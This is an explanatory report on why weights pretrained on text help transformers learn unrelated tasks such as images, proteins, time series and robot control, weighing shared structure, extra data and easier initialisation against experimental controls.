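# Why language pretraining helps on unrelated tasks: general structure or more data

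## How weights trained on text are reused for other sequences

A neural network computes its output using millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly, example after example, until the outputs are close to the right answers. Few practitioners now start from random weights. Instead, they take a network already trained on a very large body of data, usually text, and train it further on their own task. The long first phase is called pretraining, and the second is called fine-tuning.

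Pretraining on text unsurprisingly helps with other text tasks. For example, a network that already handles English grammar needs fewer labelled film reviews to learn to tell praise from complaint. Pretraining on text often also helps with tasks that contain no words. Researchers have put text-trained weights into networks that classify images, forecast time series, sort proteins by shape and control simulated robots. These networks have often learned faster than identical ones that started with random weights, and have sometimes ended up more accurate. Such improvement on one kind of data from earlier training on another is called cross-domain transfer.

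### The transformer and next-token prediction

Most of the experiments use the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). It has a body between an input layer and an output layer.

Before the network can process text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The input layer is a table with one row of numbers per vocabulary entry, and it replaces each token with its row, called the token's embedding. The language model Llama 3 70B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and 8,192 numbers for each, according to *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (Serret, 2026), so its table holds roughly a billion weights. The network also needs the order of the tokens, which many models supply by adding a second vector, the positional embedding, to each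 token's embedding.

The body is a stack of layers, each with a feedforward part and an attention part, which moves information between positions. At every position, the attention part multiplies the current vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. In "the nurse dropped the coins and picked them up", it compares the query at "them" with the key at each position up to and including "them". The attention weight on position $j$, seen from position $i$, is proportional to $\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})$, where $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the weights add up to one. The result at "them" is the weighted average of the values. If training has shaped the matrices so that a pronoun's query matches the key of the noun it stands for, much of the information about "coins" ends up at "them". Each layer has several attention heads, which make such comparisons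 in parallel with their own matrices.

The feedforward part works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function (in the original design, one that sets negative numbers to zero) and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Normalisation steps around both parts bring the vectors to a standard mean and spread, then apply a learned scale and shift. The smallest version of GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model that much of this research is based on, has 12 layers and represents each position with 768 numbers.

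The output layer turns the last vector into one score for every entry in the vocabulary, and a formula converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. If the text so far is "The capital of Norway is" and the next token is "Oslo", a network that gave "Oslo" a probability of 0.1 has a loss of $-\ln 0.1$, or about 2.3, at that position. At a probability of 0.8, the loss is about 0.2. Training adjusts all the weights to lower the average loss. Nobody has to label anything, because the text already contains the correct next token at every position. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2 as trained "simply to predict the next word in 40GB of Internet text".

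### Moving the body to another domain

The body of the network can process any list of vectors of the right dimension, whether or not they represent words, and it produces another list of the same size. Only the input and output layers depend on a vocabulary, so only they must be replaced.

Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, reused GPT-2's weights in about the simplest way possible. For handwritten digits, they cut each 32-by-32-pixel image into 64 patches of 4 by 4 pixels, making each patch a token of 16 numbers. They replaced the word embeddings with a new input layer, a single matrix that turns 16 numbers into 768. They kept the 12 layers of the body, with their text-trained weights. They replaced the output layer with another single matrix, which turns the vector at the last position into ten scores, one per digit. Both new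 matrices started out random, so at first the body received vectors that didn't resemble any word's, and the scores were useless. They then began fine-tuning on labelled digits.

Other kinds of data need only a different definition of a token. The last row of the table below comes from *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Reid, Yamada and Gu, 2022), which treats recordings of simulated robots as sequences. The other rows come from Lu and colleagues.

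| Data | One token | What the new output layer predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Two strings of 5 bits | one bit | for each pair of bits, whether they differ |
| Handwritten digit | a patch of 16 pixels | which of 10 digits |
| Protein | one amino acid, out of 25 kinds | which of 1,195 folded shapes |
| Simulated robot | the reward still to come, the robot's state, or its action | the next action |

Each moment of a robot recording yields three tokens of different types, and Reid and colleagues gave each type its own input matrix. Their network outputs numbers instead of probabilities over words, and the training loss is the squared distance between those numbers and the action in the recording.

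In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) reused the model's existing vocabulary rather than replacing the input and output layers outright. They divided the range of a time series into 1,024 bins and assigned these to the first 1,024 vocabulary entries, so a temperature reading might start with the embedding previously used for a comma. *Logic Before Language* (2026) transfers weights in the other direction, from symbolic logic to text. It first trains a network on formal derivations, then replaces the symbol embeddings and output layer with random ones sized for English and trains the whole network on text.

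The experimenter then chooses whether to train all the weights or only the new parts, keeping the body's weights frozen, meaning fixed at their pretrained values. The error signal still passes back through a frozen body to the input layer. A body described as frozen may still have some weights that change. Lu and colleagues, for example, froze the attention and feedforward weights but trained the normalisation scales and shifts and the positional embeddings. For a ten-class image task, about 107,000 of the 124 million weights were trainable, or 0.09%. In their own frozen test, Reid and colleagues trained only the layers that carry robot data into and out of the body. The most common compromise between full training and freezing is LoRA, which keeps the large matrices frozen and trains a small correction to each.

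Freezing the pretrained body and fine-tuning the whole model give different evidence. With a frozen body, as Lu and colleagues point out, tokens can exchange information only through attention weights learned from text, since the new input and output layers handle one position at a time. Success then depends on computations the body could already do, even if the new input layer had to learn how to trigger them. Full fine-tuning usually gives the model more freedom to fit the target task, but it can overwrite what the model learned in pretraining. A good result from full fine-tuning shows that the starting point mattered, but it is much weaker evidence of which part survived.

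Interpreting either result requires a comparison, usually with a random-start baseline, which is the same network with the same new input and output layers, trained on the same target data from random weights. A frozen body can be compared with two baselines. One is a random body that is also frozen, which isolates the effect of the pretrained values. The other is a random body trained in full, which comes closer to testing whether the text-trained body is worth using. A frozen pretrained network may do better than the first and worse than the second.

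### Three meanings of "it helps"

A claim that pretraining helps can mean that the network reaches a higher final accuracy, needs fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy, or needs fewer target examples. These benefits often occur together, but not always. The figures below are invented. They show the test accuracy, in percent, of a pretrained network and its random-start baseline on a ten-class task, with 10,000 training examples and with 1,000.

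| Training steps | Pretrained, 10,000 examples | Random start, 10,000 examples | Pretrained, 1,000 examples | Random start, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 70 | 20 | 58 | 18 |
| 2,000 | 80 | 35 | 66 | 30 |
| 4,000 | 84 | 60 | 70 | 43 |
| 8,000 | 85 | 75 | 70 | 50 |
| 16,000 | 85 | 84 | 70 | 50 |
| 32,000 | 85 | 85 | 70 | 50 |

With 10,000 examples, both networks reach the same final accuracy of 85%, but the pretrained network reaches 84% after 4,000 steps while the other takes 16,000. Someone who stopped both runs at step 4,000 would have reported 84% against 60% and might well have mistaken faster learning for a higher final accuracy.

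With 1,000 examples, the random-start network levels off at 50%, and no amount of further training closes the gap with the pretrained network's 70%. If it would need 4,000 examples to reach 70%, pretraining has saved 3,000 examples. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) measures the benefit of pretraining this way, as the additional target data that a random-start network of the same size would need to reach the same loss. In this invented case, the same pretrained weights save 3,000 examples with the small dataset and none with the large one.

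Real training curves differ in much the same way. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) trained networks to find objects in photographs, with and without pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Both phases used images, so this was not cross-domain transfer, but the same comparison applies. With 10,000 target images, the pretrained network scored 26.0 on the standard precision measure after 60,000 steps, and the random-start network scored 25.9 after 220,000. With 1,000 images, the scores were 9.9 with pretraining and 3.5 without. The random-start network eventually fitted those 1,000 training images just as well, but it did much worse on new ones. The researchers had chosen training settings that suited the pretrained network, which can bias any such comparison. When they searched for settings that suited the random-start network,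 its score rose to 5.4, still far below 9.9.

Starting from pretrained weights can greatly reduce the number of training steps a new task needs. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) reports a 17-fold reduction, averaged over a range of image datasets, from about 19,500 steps to about 1,150 to come close to the best result. These figures exclude pretraining. He and colleagues found that random-start networks caught up after roughly as much computation as pretraining and fine-tuning had taken together. The reduction helps anyone who can download the pretrained weights for free, but it is much less impressive as a measure of how efficiently the network learned.

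The image experiments in *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias* (Luo and Shen, 2026) are a reasonable example of language pretraining improving final accuracy in another domain. Luo and Shen attached a new patch-input layer to text-trained bodies and trained them on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, then did the same from random weights. GPT-2 reached 87.1% on test images with pretraining and 86.0% without. For Llama 3.2-1B, a larger language model, the figures were 89.4% and 79.7%. All four networks classified at least 98.7% of their training images correctly, so the random-start versions were not short of training time. However, the ten-point gap for Llama somewhat overstates the benefit of pretraining. From random weights, the larger network did worse than the smaller one, which suggests that it was poorly suited to a dataset of this size and that part of the gap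 reflects a weak baseline. The results on the much bigger ImageNet are harder to interpret because limited resources made Luo and Shen stop the Llama runs after 50 passes through the data. By then the random-start network had reached only 66.3% on its own training images, against 73.8% for the pretrained one, so the difference in test accuracy may partly reflect how fast each network learned.

Even within forecasting, researchers can disagree about whether text pretraining only speeds up training or also improves the final result. Roger and colleagues found that it gave a forecasting network a long head start, but a randomly initialized version had caught up by the end of training. Riachi, Rasul and colleagues (2025) used a different language model and reported the opposite in *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up*.

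All three measures show how much pretraining helped, but not why. Reid and colleagues pretrained a small transformer on Wikipedia articles and then fine-tuned it on recordings of simulated hopping and walking machines. It finished training several times sooner than the usual network that starts from random weights, even though an encyclopedia doesn't describe the joint angles of a simulated robot. The matrices that fed those angles into the network were new and started from random numbers, and the old output layer, which produced probabilities for words, wasn't used to choose actions. The pretrained weights that remained were mostly in the body of the network, in matrices that compare positions and matrices that transform vectors, all adjusted to better predict the next word of an article. These weights may carry out computations that are as useful for robot recordings as for prose, pretraining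 may have acted like additional training data, or it may just have left the weights in a state from which almost any training goes more smoothly.

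## The competing explanations and the controls that separate them

### Shared structure, extra data or an easier start

The shared-structure explanation is that the pretrained weights carry out computations useful for both text and the target data. One example is an induction circuit, a group of attention heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copies what came next. If a sequence contains "7 3 9" and, much later, "7 3" again, the circuit predicts 9. It doesn't use the meaning of the symbols, so the same heads could continue a name in a novel, a phrase in a melody or a cycle in a sensor's readings. If training on text builds such a circuit and the target data contain repeats, the pretrained network starts with a computation that a randomly initialized network still has to learn.

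Lu and colleagues proposed an ambitious version of the general-structure explanation. They hypothesized that attention layers trained on a plentiful kind of data, such as text, can pick out features that are useful in any sequence. They called this "universal computation", meaning an ability to learn useful representations across many kinds of data. This is a weaker sense of "universal" than in computer science, where a universal machine can run any program. A more modest version of the explanation is that text and a particular target task have one or two computations in common. Most of the experiments can support the modest version at best.

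The extra-data explanation comes in two versions, which need different tests. In the volume version, pretraining helps only because it adds training, so the same amount of training on any other data would help as much. This version doesn't explain why training on unrelated data should help at all, but it is a sensible default, because a claim that text is special requires evidence that the same amount of other data helps less. In the overlap version, pretraining helps because the text corpus already contained data like the target. A large crawl of the web includes computer code, football tables and columns of temperatures, so a network that later learns to write Python or forecast the weather may already have trained on something similar. Overlap is much less plausible for the joint angles of a simulated robot.

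The easier-start explanation attributes the benefit to the scale and gradients of the weights, regardless of what the network learned. Multiplying a vector of $d$ numbers by a square matrix of independent random weights, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, changes the vector's length by a factor of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. For GPT-2's 768-number vectors and default $\sigma$ of 0.02, the factor is about 0.55. Twelve such multiplications would shrink a vector more than a thousandfold. The error signal would shrink about as much on its way back, so the first layers would hardly train. With $\sigma = 0.06$, the vector would grow more than 400-fold, and near $\sigma = 0.036$ it would keep its length. The effect is milder in real transformers because they have normalisation steps and shortcuts that carry vectors past each part of a layer. The starting scale still matters a good deal,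 and pretraining adjusts it layer by layer as a side effect of learning anything.

*Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) favours this third explanation. In its experiments, simple random sequences prepared a network for robot control at least as well as Wikipedia did. It concludes that feature transfer is unlikely and tentatively suggests that pretraining may have made later optimization smoother.

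Luo and Shen found similar evidence when they replaced some of the labels in a set of photographs with random ones, which no rule can predict, so a network can only memorise them. GPT-2 still reached clearly higher accuracy on its training images when it started from text-trained weights than when it started from random weights. Structure shared between prose and random labels can't explain the difference. However, the photographs were real, and the pretrained layers may have made individual pictures easier to tell apart, which would be a computation shared between the two tasks.

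### Why "worth so much extra data" doesn't identify a cause

One person has tossed a coin 20 times and seen 10 heads. Another has never tossed it but has examined it, found it symmetrical, and gives that finding as much weight as 20 evenly split tosses. Both then see three heads in four more tosses and put the chance of heads at $(10+3)/(20+4)$, or about 0.54. We can fairly say that the examination was worth 20 tosses, even though nobody made them.

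Hernandez and colleagues measure the value of pretraining by how much target data it saves. Suppose a randomly initialized network needs 3,000 target sequences to learn to copy repeats. A network that has already learned an induction circuit from text saves roughly those 3,000, even if the text contained nothing like the target. Well-scaled starting weights can also save data, because a badly scaled network may learn less from each example in the time available. Shared structure, overlap between the text and the target data, and good scaling can all produce a saving, so its size doesn't show which one caused it.

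The explanations can also all be true at once. A single pretraining run may build an induction circuit, include some target-like passages and leave the layers well scaled. The useful question is how much each contributes to a given gain, and the answer may well differ between sorting proteins and forecasting electricity demand. The separate contributions may also not add up to the total gain. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) moved parts of a pretrained network into a randomly initialized one. The first layer and a set of later attention heads each recovered little of the gain alone but most of it together, so no single percentage of the gain can be attributed to the heads.

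### Numendil's argument for a common region of weight space

The most sweeping conclusion from these experiments appeared in August 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion forum. In *Transformer language models are doing something more general*, Numendil (2022) drew on four papers, including those by Lu and colleagues and by Reid and colleagues. Numendil argued that transfer from text to something as remote as robot control requires priors that suit both, meaning expectations about data that the network has acquired before it sees the task. Numendil concluded that such priors must exist, but labelled the argument speculative.

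Numendil took this as evidence for two hypotheses. The first is that well-trained transformers, whatever their task, occupy the same relatively small part of the space of possible weights. The second is that most of the steps in a training run from scratch go into reaching that part, and relatively few into learning the task itself. If both are right, today's language models contain a sparser and far more efficient architecture. Numendil was confident that this architecture exists, because children learn to speak without terabytes of text, and fairly confident that it is simple, because the human genome is too small to encode complex priors. Numendil also suggested that induction heads might link the statistics of language to a network's ability to learn from a few examples in its input.

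Six readers replied. DanArmak distinguished between a general property that networks can learn and the architecture that learns it, and said that one efficient architecture is little evidence about others, including the brain's. He added that the more a property depends on features specific to language, the less likely it is to help on other tasks. Hastings asked whether models can learn from a few examples in a prompt only when the original training data represented the task, which is the overlap question in another setting. zoop doubted that storing what a network has learned more compactly would also let it learn from less data. Nathan Helm-Burger saw a possible answer to the apparent need for ever more data. gwern pointed to an essay on generalization, and michaelklachko pointed to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large random network contains a small subnetwork that could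 reach similar accuracy if trained by itself.

The first step of the argument is the weakest. Transfer shows that common priors exist only if nothing else could have produced it, but an easier starting point for training could also have done so. The robot results with random sequences, which came out a year after the post, undercut one of its examples. The two hypotheses are stronger than the argument for them, because neither depends on why the common region is a good place for a network to be. The reason could be that networks there share computations, or just that they are well scaled.

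Later work gives the first hypothesis some support. In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) analysed the weights of more than 1,200 models. For each architecture, they lined up the weights of many trained networks, subtracted the average and found the directions in which the networks differed most. A few directions accounted for most of the variation, even among networks trained on different data.

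This still falls short of Numendil's proposal. The method compares only networks with the same architecture. Kaushik and colleagues also present their theorem as a result about estimating a shared subspace from a sample of models, so whether that subspace exists remains an empirical question. About 500 of their models were small corrections to one pretrained language model, Mistral-7B, and agreement among those is weak evidence about where training leads from different random starts. Some of the other collections were trained from scratch, and agreement among those is better evidence. None of this shows how many training steps a network takes to reach the subspace.

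The second hypothesis implies that a well-pretrained network needs to change less in later training, and *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) reports something like this. Networks trained first on artificial grammars, music or one type of cellular automaton (a grid of cells updated by a fixed rule) changed their attention weights less while learning language than networks that started from random weights. Training first on some other sources changed the weights a lot, but learning language then changed them as much as it did from a random start. The size of the change is a rough guide, though. *From Natural Images to Medical Scans* (2026), a study of image generators, found that how much a part of the network had changed didn't predict how much the result depended on that part.

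### What each explanation predicts

A study of protein models has a more finely divided list of hypotheses. These models learn to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences, much as a language model predicts words. Li, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Reuse and Scaling*, considered four reasons why that might help with a later task, such as predicting the temperature at which a protein melts:

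- Feature reuse: pretraining finds general features of protein biology, so larger models, deeper layers and longer pretraining should all help more.
- Reuse of low-level features: only simple features carry over, so early layers and early stages of pretraining should do about as well.
- Weight statistics: pretraining sets a sensible scale, so a random rearrangement of the pretrained weights should do about as well.
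- Architecture: a large network produces some useful features by chance, so random weights should do about as well.

Nearly all the tasks benefited from pretraining, but most didn't benefit further from bigger or better-pretrained models, as one would expect if pretraining helped mainly through low-level features. This report counts the reuse of both low-level and high-level features as shared structure. In transfer from text, if the useful computation is a copying circuit that forms early in training, a much better language model needn't transfer any better. The absence of further gains therefore doesn't refute shared structure.

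Li and colleagues mostly passed the frozen model's output to a linear predictor, so how easily the model itself trains couldn't affect their results. They rearranged the model's weights to test whether random features of the right scale were good enough. Using the same control while fine-tuning the whole network would also test whether the rearranged weights are easy to train.

The explanations differ most clearly about which source data should help. If shared structure explains the benefit, a source should help when predicting it requires a computation that the target task also needs. Meaningless bracket sequences could then help as much as prose, while tokens with no pattern should not help at all. If data volume explains the benefit, almost any source should help, and more data should help more. If pretraining only makes the start of training easier, almost any source should also work,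 but a short pretraining phase may be enough because further adjustment helps little once the weights have a good scale. If overlap explains the benefit, only sources with passages similar to the target data should help.

If transfer depends on shared structure, it should also weaken as domains grow further apart. Ma, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Modality Knowledge Alignment for Cross-Modality Transfer*, took a network pretrained on photographs and fine-tuned it on one of four tasks, then tested how well it still distinguished classes of photographs. Fine-tuning on images preserved or improved this ability, while fine-tuning on muscle signals or sound clips damaged it. They concluded that distant tasks reuse less of the original knowledge. They also cite earlier work in which training from scratch beat ordinary fine-tuning of a pretrained model for some targets. Such failures would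 be surprising if pretraining only gave weights a good scale.

A network can get worse at its original task and still keep the computations that help with the new one. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) found that networks trained on synthetic sequences began to lose their ability to predict those sequences as soon as training on text began, which they interpreted as a sign of overwriting. Fittschen and colleagues examined the insides of their own networks after the same kind of switch and found the copying heads still in their original positions. Performance on the original task is therefore at best indirect evidence of which computations survive.

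Both explanations predict that the benefit of pretraining shrinks as target data grow, so observing this does little to separate them. If pretraining is equivalent to a fixed number of extra target examples, its benefit must shrink. Suppose the loss is proportional to $D^{-0.1}$, where $D$ is the number of examples, and pretraining counts as one million of them. With one million target examples, pretraining doubles the effective dataset and cuts the loss by about 7%. With 100 million, it cuts the loss by 0.1%. Shared structure also predicts a shrinking benefit, because a randomly initialized network will eventually learn the same computation if the target data require it. The timing is more informative. Under shared structure, the gap between the pretrained and randomly initialized networks should close as the latter learns that computation, which researchers can check by measuring both the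 gap and the computation during training.

The benefit of an easier start should shrink as training continues, so a lasting gain counts against the simplest version of the easier-start explanation. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) extended training to 100 billion tokens, partly because gains in shorter runs might be temporary effects of initialization. Their gains lasted. This doesn't prove that shared structure is responsible, because some effects of initialization also last a long time. In one of Stern and colleagues' experiments, a poor choice of starting scale still held a network back after about nine billion tokens.

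The third prediction is that if pretraining helps only through the scale of the weights, new random weights with the pretrained mean and spread in each layer should give the full benefit. If it helps through shared computations or overlap with the target, the new weights should give little benefit, because redrawing the weights destroys whatever the network learned.

### The controls

The table lists the main controls. Most of them can count against an explanation only if the result goes one particular way.

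| Control | What it holds fixed | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned random start | network and target data, with the best settings found for each start | an easier start that ordinary tuning could supply |
| Statistics-only start | mean and spread of the weights in each layer | weight scale as the whole cause, if the gain shrinks |
| Equal volume of other data | length of the first phase | volume, if the other data help less |
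| Independent random tokens | length and procedure of the first phase, with no patterns to learn | a need for shared structure or overlap, if the gain remains |
| Corpus filtering | amount and general kind of text | overlap, if the gain remains without target-like passages |
| Matched compute | total computation | volume, if pretraining still wins |
| Transplanting or erasing components | everything outside the chosen components | a diffuse effect of volume or scale, if a few components carry the gain |
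| Hand-built components | ordinary random weight scale, with no source data | volume, overlap and scale as necessary causes, if they do as well as pretrained ones |

The first control concerns the learning rate, the training setting that determines how far each step moves the weights. Leaving this control out can make an effect appear where none exists. The invented figures below show the test accuracy, in percent, of the same network trained from two different starting points.

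| Learning rate | Text-pretrained | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 68 | 43 |
| 0.0003 | 71 | 65 |
| 0.0001 | 70 | 71 |

A researcher who tried only a learning rate of 0.001 would report a benefit of 25 points. With the best learning rate for each start, both networks reach 71%, so there is no benefit. The pretrained network is less sensitive to a poorly chosen learning rate, which is convenient and is a kind of easier start, but it would be a mistake to attribute this to anything in the pretraining text.

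Tuning the training settings has changed the results of published comparisons. Lu and colleagues used one learning rate for nearly all their tasks and found that a frozen text-trained network performed about as well as fully trained ones. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, repeated four of the tasks with a wide range of rates, and full training did better on all four. Pretraining still helped on some of them, so tuning overturned the claim about freezing but did not eliminate transfer. The scale of the initial weights also needs tuning. Stern and colleagues reproduced a reported gain from synthetic pretraining, then reduced the initial spread of the token embeddings from 1 to 0.02. The change helped the random-start network more than pretraining had, and when they applied it to both networks, the gap disappeared. When a full search for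 each start would take too much compute, researchers have to choose which start to tune for. Fittschen and colleagues tuned their learning rates on random-start networks, so any bias worked against the effect they were looking for.

#### Copying the statistics of the weights

The statistics-only start came from research on medical images. In *Transfusion* (2019), networks were given new random weights that matched the mean and variance of weights trained on photographs. These networks kept none of the features learned from the photographs, yet they learned to read medical images faster than networks with an ordinary random start. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) compared copied weights, copied statistics and a random start, and the results varied with the network and the dataset. For convolutional networks, an older design for images, copied statistics accounted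 for most of the small gains on large datasets. A transformer gained a lot on the same datasets, but only from copied weights. On the dataset closest to ordinary photographs, every network benefited from reusing features.

Results for sequences are also mixed. *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks* (2022) reports that, on two language tasks, using only the mean and spread of synthetically pretrained weights gave over 70% of the benefit of those weights, but on average only 39% of the benefit of pretraining on natural text. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) shuffled the pretrained weights within each layer, which keeps their values but loses their arrangement. Some of the benefit remained for sorting numbers and modelling language, but performance fell sharply on finding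 an item in a long list and adding numbers. Lu and colleagues found that weight statistics helped on most of their tasks but didn't match the pretrained weights overall. In *From Natural Images to Medical Scans*, the weights from natural images outperformed matched statistics, pretraining on medical images, and more medical training data.

The scale of the weights is often part of the benefit but seldom all of it. When randomly redrawn weights with the same mean and spread fail to reproduce the full benefit, however, that rules out less than researchers sometimes conclude, because mean and spread are crude summaries. For example, pretraining might make a head's query and key matrices similar, so that every token attends mainly to itself. Redrawing the two matrices keeps their spread but destroys this similarity, which might help with almost any later task by giving the layers above a clean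 copy of each token. Whether that counts as a shared computation or an easier start is partly a matter of definition, and no experiment with weight statistics will settle it.

#### Changing what the network sees first

Training the network on an equal amount of other data directly tests whether the gain comes from volume alone. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared a short first phase on bracket sequences with an equally long one on held-out text from the main training corpus. The extra text made little difference, so they attributed the gain to the brackets and not to the additional steps. This is a good control, but it may slightly understate the benefit of text as a first phase because they reset the optimizer, the procedure that sizes each weight update using a record of earlier ones, between phases. Experimenters usually do this, but Stern and colleagues found that the reset worsened the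 final result of their own text control, so they ran it as one continuous phase instead.

Pretraining on independent random tokens is a harsher control. If every token is equally likely whatever came before, the best possible prediction gives them all the same probability, so the network has no pattern to learn, though training still changes its weights. If this pretraining works as well as text, the target task doesn't need anything that text could have taught. If text works better, the result is harder to interpret. A network trained on random tokens soon learns to give equal probabilities, and after that the updates are mostly noise, so its weights may end up with a different scale from text-trained ones. That difference alone could explain text's advantage. Combining this control with a statistics-only start would help separate the effect of scale from the effect of what the network learned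 from text.

Corpus filtering is the direct test for overlap. To find out whether English text helps with Python only because web pages contain code, an experimenter would remove the code, pretrain a new network on the remaining text, and fine-tune both the original and new networks on Python. A third network should be pretrained with the same amount of text removed at random, since a smaller corpus might do worse for that reason alone. The filter will miss some code, and the experimenter must decide whether text such as a numbered recipe counts as code-like. The test also requires pretraining again. Fittschen and colleagues instead kept their English source and target texts separate, which takes less compute. That excludes repeated passages, but both sets of text still came from the same kind of English web page. Their German and Turkish sources are a stronger test, and pretraining on these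 also gave much of the early benefit.

Matching compute answers the more practical question of whether pretraining is a better use of computation than more training on the target data. In an additive comparison, the pretrained network gets its first phase on top of the full target training, so it has had more training overall. In a matched comparison, the random-start network spends the same total computation on target data, repeating them if they are scarce. If the pretrained network still does better, the amount of training can't be the reason. If it does worse, pretraining was a poor use of computation, but every explanation remains possible, because the first phase might have taught a useful circuit that the network could have learned from the target data with less computation.

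#### Moving, erasing and building components

The remaining controls change the weights directly. An experimenter can copy part of a pretrained network into a random one to test whether that part is enough to produce the gain, or randomize that part of the pretrained network to test whether the gain depends on it. Shinnick and colleagues transferred either the attention layers or the feedforward layers. Transferring only the attention layers often worked better than transferring the whole network, apparently because the feedforward layers had learned patterns specific to the source task. *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) repeated the test with tasks that differed more, pretraining on artificial sequences and then predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fat. For three of four sources, the attention layers alone helped at least as much as the full network.

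Transplanting whole layer types shows where the benefit is, but a well-scaled set of attention layers could produce the same result. Fittschen and colleagues therefore tested individual heads. They transplanted the first layer together with either the heads of an induction circuit or an equal number of random heads from the same pretrained layers. The induction circuit heads did much better than the random ones, a difference that data volume and general scaling don't explain.

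They then wrote an induction circuit into a random network by hand. They used measurements from the pretrained network as a guide but copied none of its weights, and they kept the new weights at the ordinary random scale. This network matched the fully pretrained one at the one training length they tested. The hand-built weights were not trained on any source text, so the gain did not require data volume, data overlap or a better weight scale. Both phases of the experiment used language, so it provides evidence about a computation that could transfer more widely but does not test transfer to robots or images. The method is also hard to extend, because the experimenter must already know which computation matters and how to write it as weights.

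## A frozen language model on bits, images and proteins

Much of the debate about transfer from text began in March 2021, when Lu and colleagues froze GPT-2's attention and feedforward layers and trained only the remaining 0.1% or so of its weights on seven tasks that contain no prose. They reported that the model did about as well as fully trained transformers. Taken at face value, this would mean that learning to predict English supplies nearly all the computation needed to classify images and proteins.

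Two of the tasks use random bits. In bit memory, the network reads five strings of 1,000 bits, then a copy of one of them with about half its bits hidden, and has to restore the original. The other, bit XOR, is the five-bit comparison described earlier. In ListOps, the network computes the value of a nested expression such as [MAX 4 3 [MIN 2 3] 1 0], which is 4. Three tasks use images: the handwritten digits of MNIST, the photographs of CIFAR-10 cut into patches, and a harder version of CIFAR-10 in which every token is a single grey pixel, so a photograph becomes a sequence of 1,024 numbers. In the last task, the network sorts proteins by shape, and the test proteins come from evolutionary groups absent from the training set.

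The comparison with full training doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, because the networks often differed in size. On CIFAR-10, the frozen GPT-2 scored 72.1% with 36 layers and 68.2% with 12, while the fully trained network scored 70.3% with three. For ListOps, pixel-by-pixel CIFAR-10 and proteins, Lu and colleagues took the fully trained scores from earlier papers, which had used transformers of other sizes. They did so because deep transformers trained from scratch on such small datasets often became unstable or overfitted, and the transformers in the earlier papers had been carefully tuned. A fully trained LSTM, an older kind of sequence network, also beat both transformers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the fully trained transformer was a fairly weak baseline on images.

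### Text-trained weights against other frozen weights

Comparing frozen bodies of the same size is cleaner. The table gives Lu and colleagues' test accuracies, in percent, for 12-layer networks. In every column, the body is frozen and the same small parts are trained.

| Task | Default random weights | Statistics-only start | Pretrained on bit memory | Pretrained on images | Pretrained on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
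| Bit memory | 75.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bit XOR | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ListOps | 34.3 | 37.4 | 35.4 | 37.4 | 38.4 |
| MNIST | 91.7 | 97.2 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.0 |
| CIFAR-10, patches | 61.7 | 56.5 | 62.6 | 72.5 | 68.2 |
| CIFAR-10, single pixels | 36.1 | 33.1 | 36.7 | 43.0 | 38.6 |
| Protein shape | 9.3 | 11.0 | 7.8 | 7.5 | 12.7 |

Text-trained weights beat default random weights on six tasks, and both solved XOR. Most of the gaps are modest: 4.1 points on ListOps, 6.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3.4 on proteins. The gap on bit memory is much larger than it looks, because a network that copies the visible bits and guesses the hidden ones gets about 75% right. The random body scored 75.8%, so it had hardly learned to look anything up, while the text-trained body restored every bit. Lu and colleagues plotted the text-trained body's attention weights and found that it attended to the stored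 string most similar to the damaged copy. Finding an earlier match and copying from it is close to what an induction circuit does in text. This looks like good evidence for shared structure, but the results in the statistics-only column weaken it.

On MNIST, pretraining on random bit strings or photographs worked practically as well as pretraining on text. On the CIFAR-10 tasks, photographs worked best, as one would expect. On proteins, only text helped, and the other two sources left the network below its random baseline. Lu and colleagues suggest that proteins resemble language, since both consist of discrete units with a kind of grammar. The protein result counts against the volume version of the extra-data explanation, but it rests on one run per source, and the scores range only from 7.5% to 12.7%.

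Text-trained weights also often reached their final accuracy sooner. They needed about 500 steps on XOR, compared with about 20,000 for random weights, and 2,000 on ListOps, compared with 6,000. They were no faster on patch-based CIFAR-10 or proteins. These comparisons used the same learning rate for both sets of weights, so some of the difference may be because that rate suited one set better.

A test with fewer layers is better evidence that text-trained attention does something useful. Lu and colleagues kept only the first few layers of the body and trained just the output layer and the normalisation scales and shifts on ListOps. With two layers, the text-trained body scored 36% and the random one scored 16%, about the same as frozen LSTMs. With six layers, the scores were 38% and 35%. A random body can apparently combine information from different tokens, but it needs more layers to do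 so. When they trained only the output layer, 12 text-trained layers still scored 33%, while 12 random layers scored only 17%.

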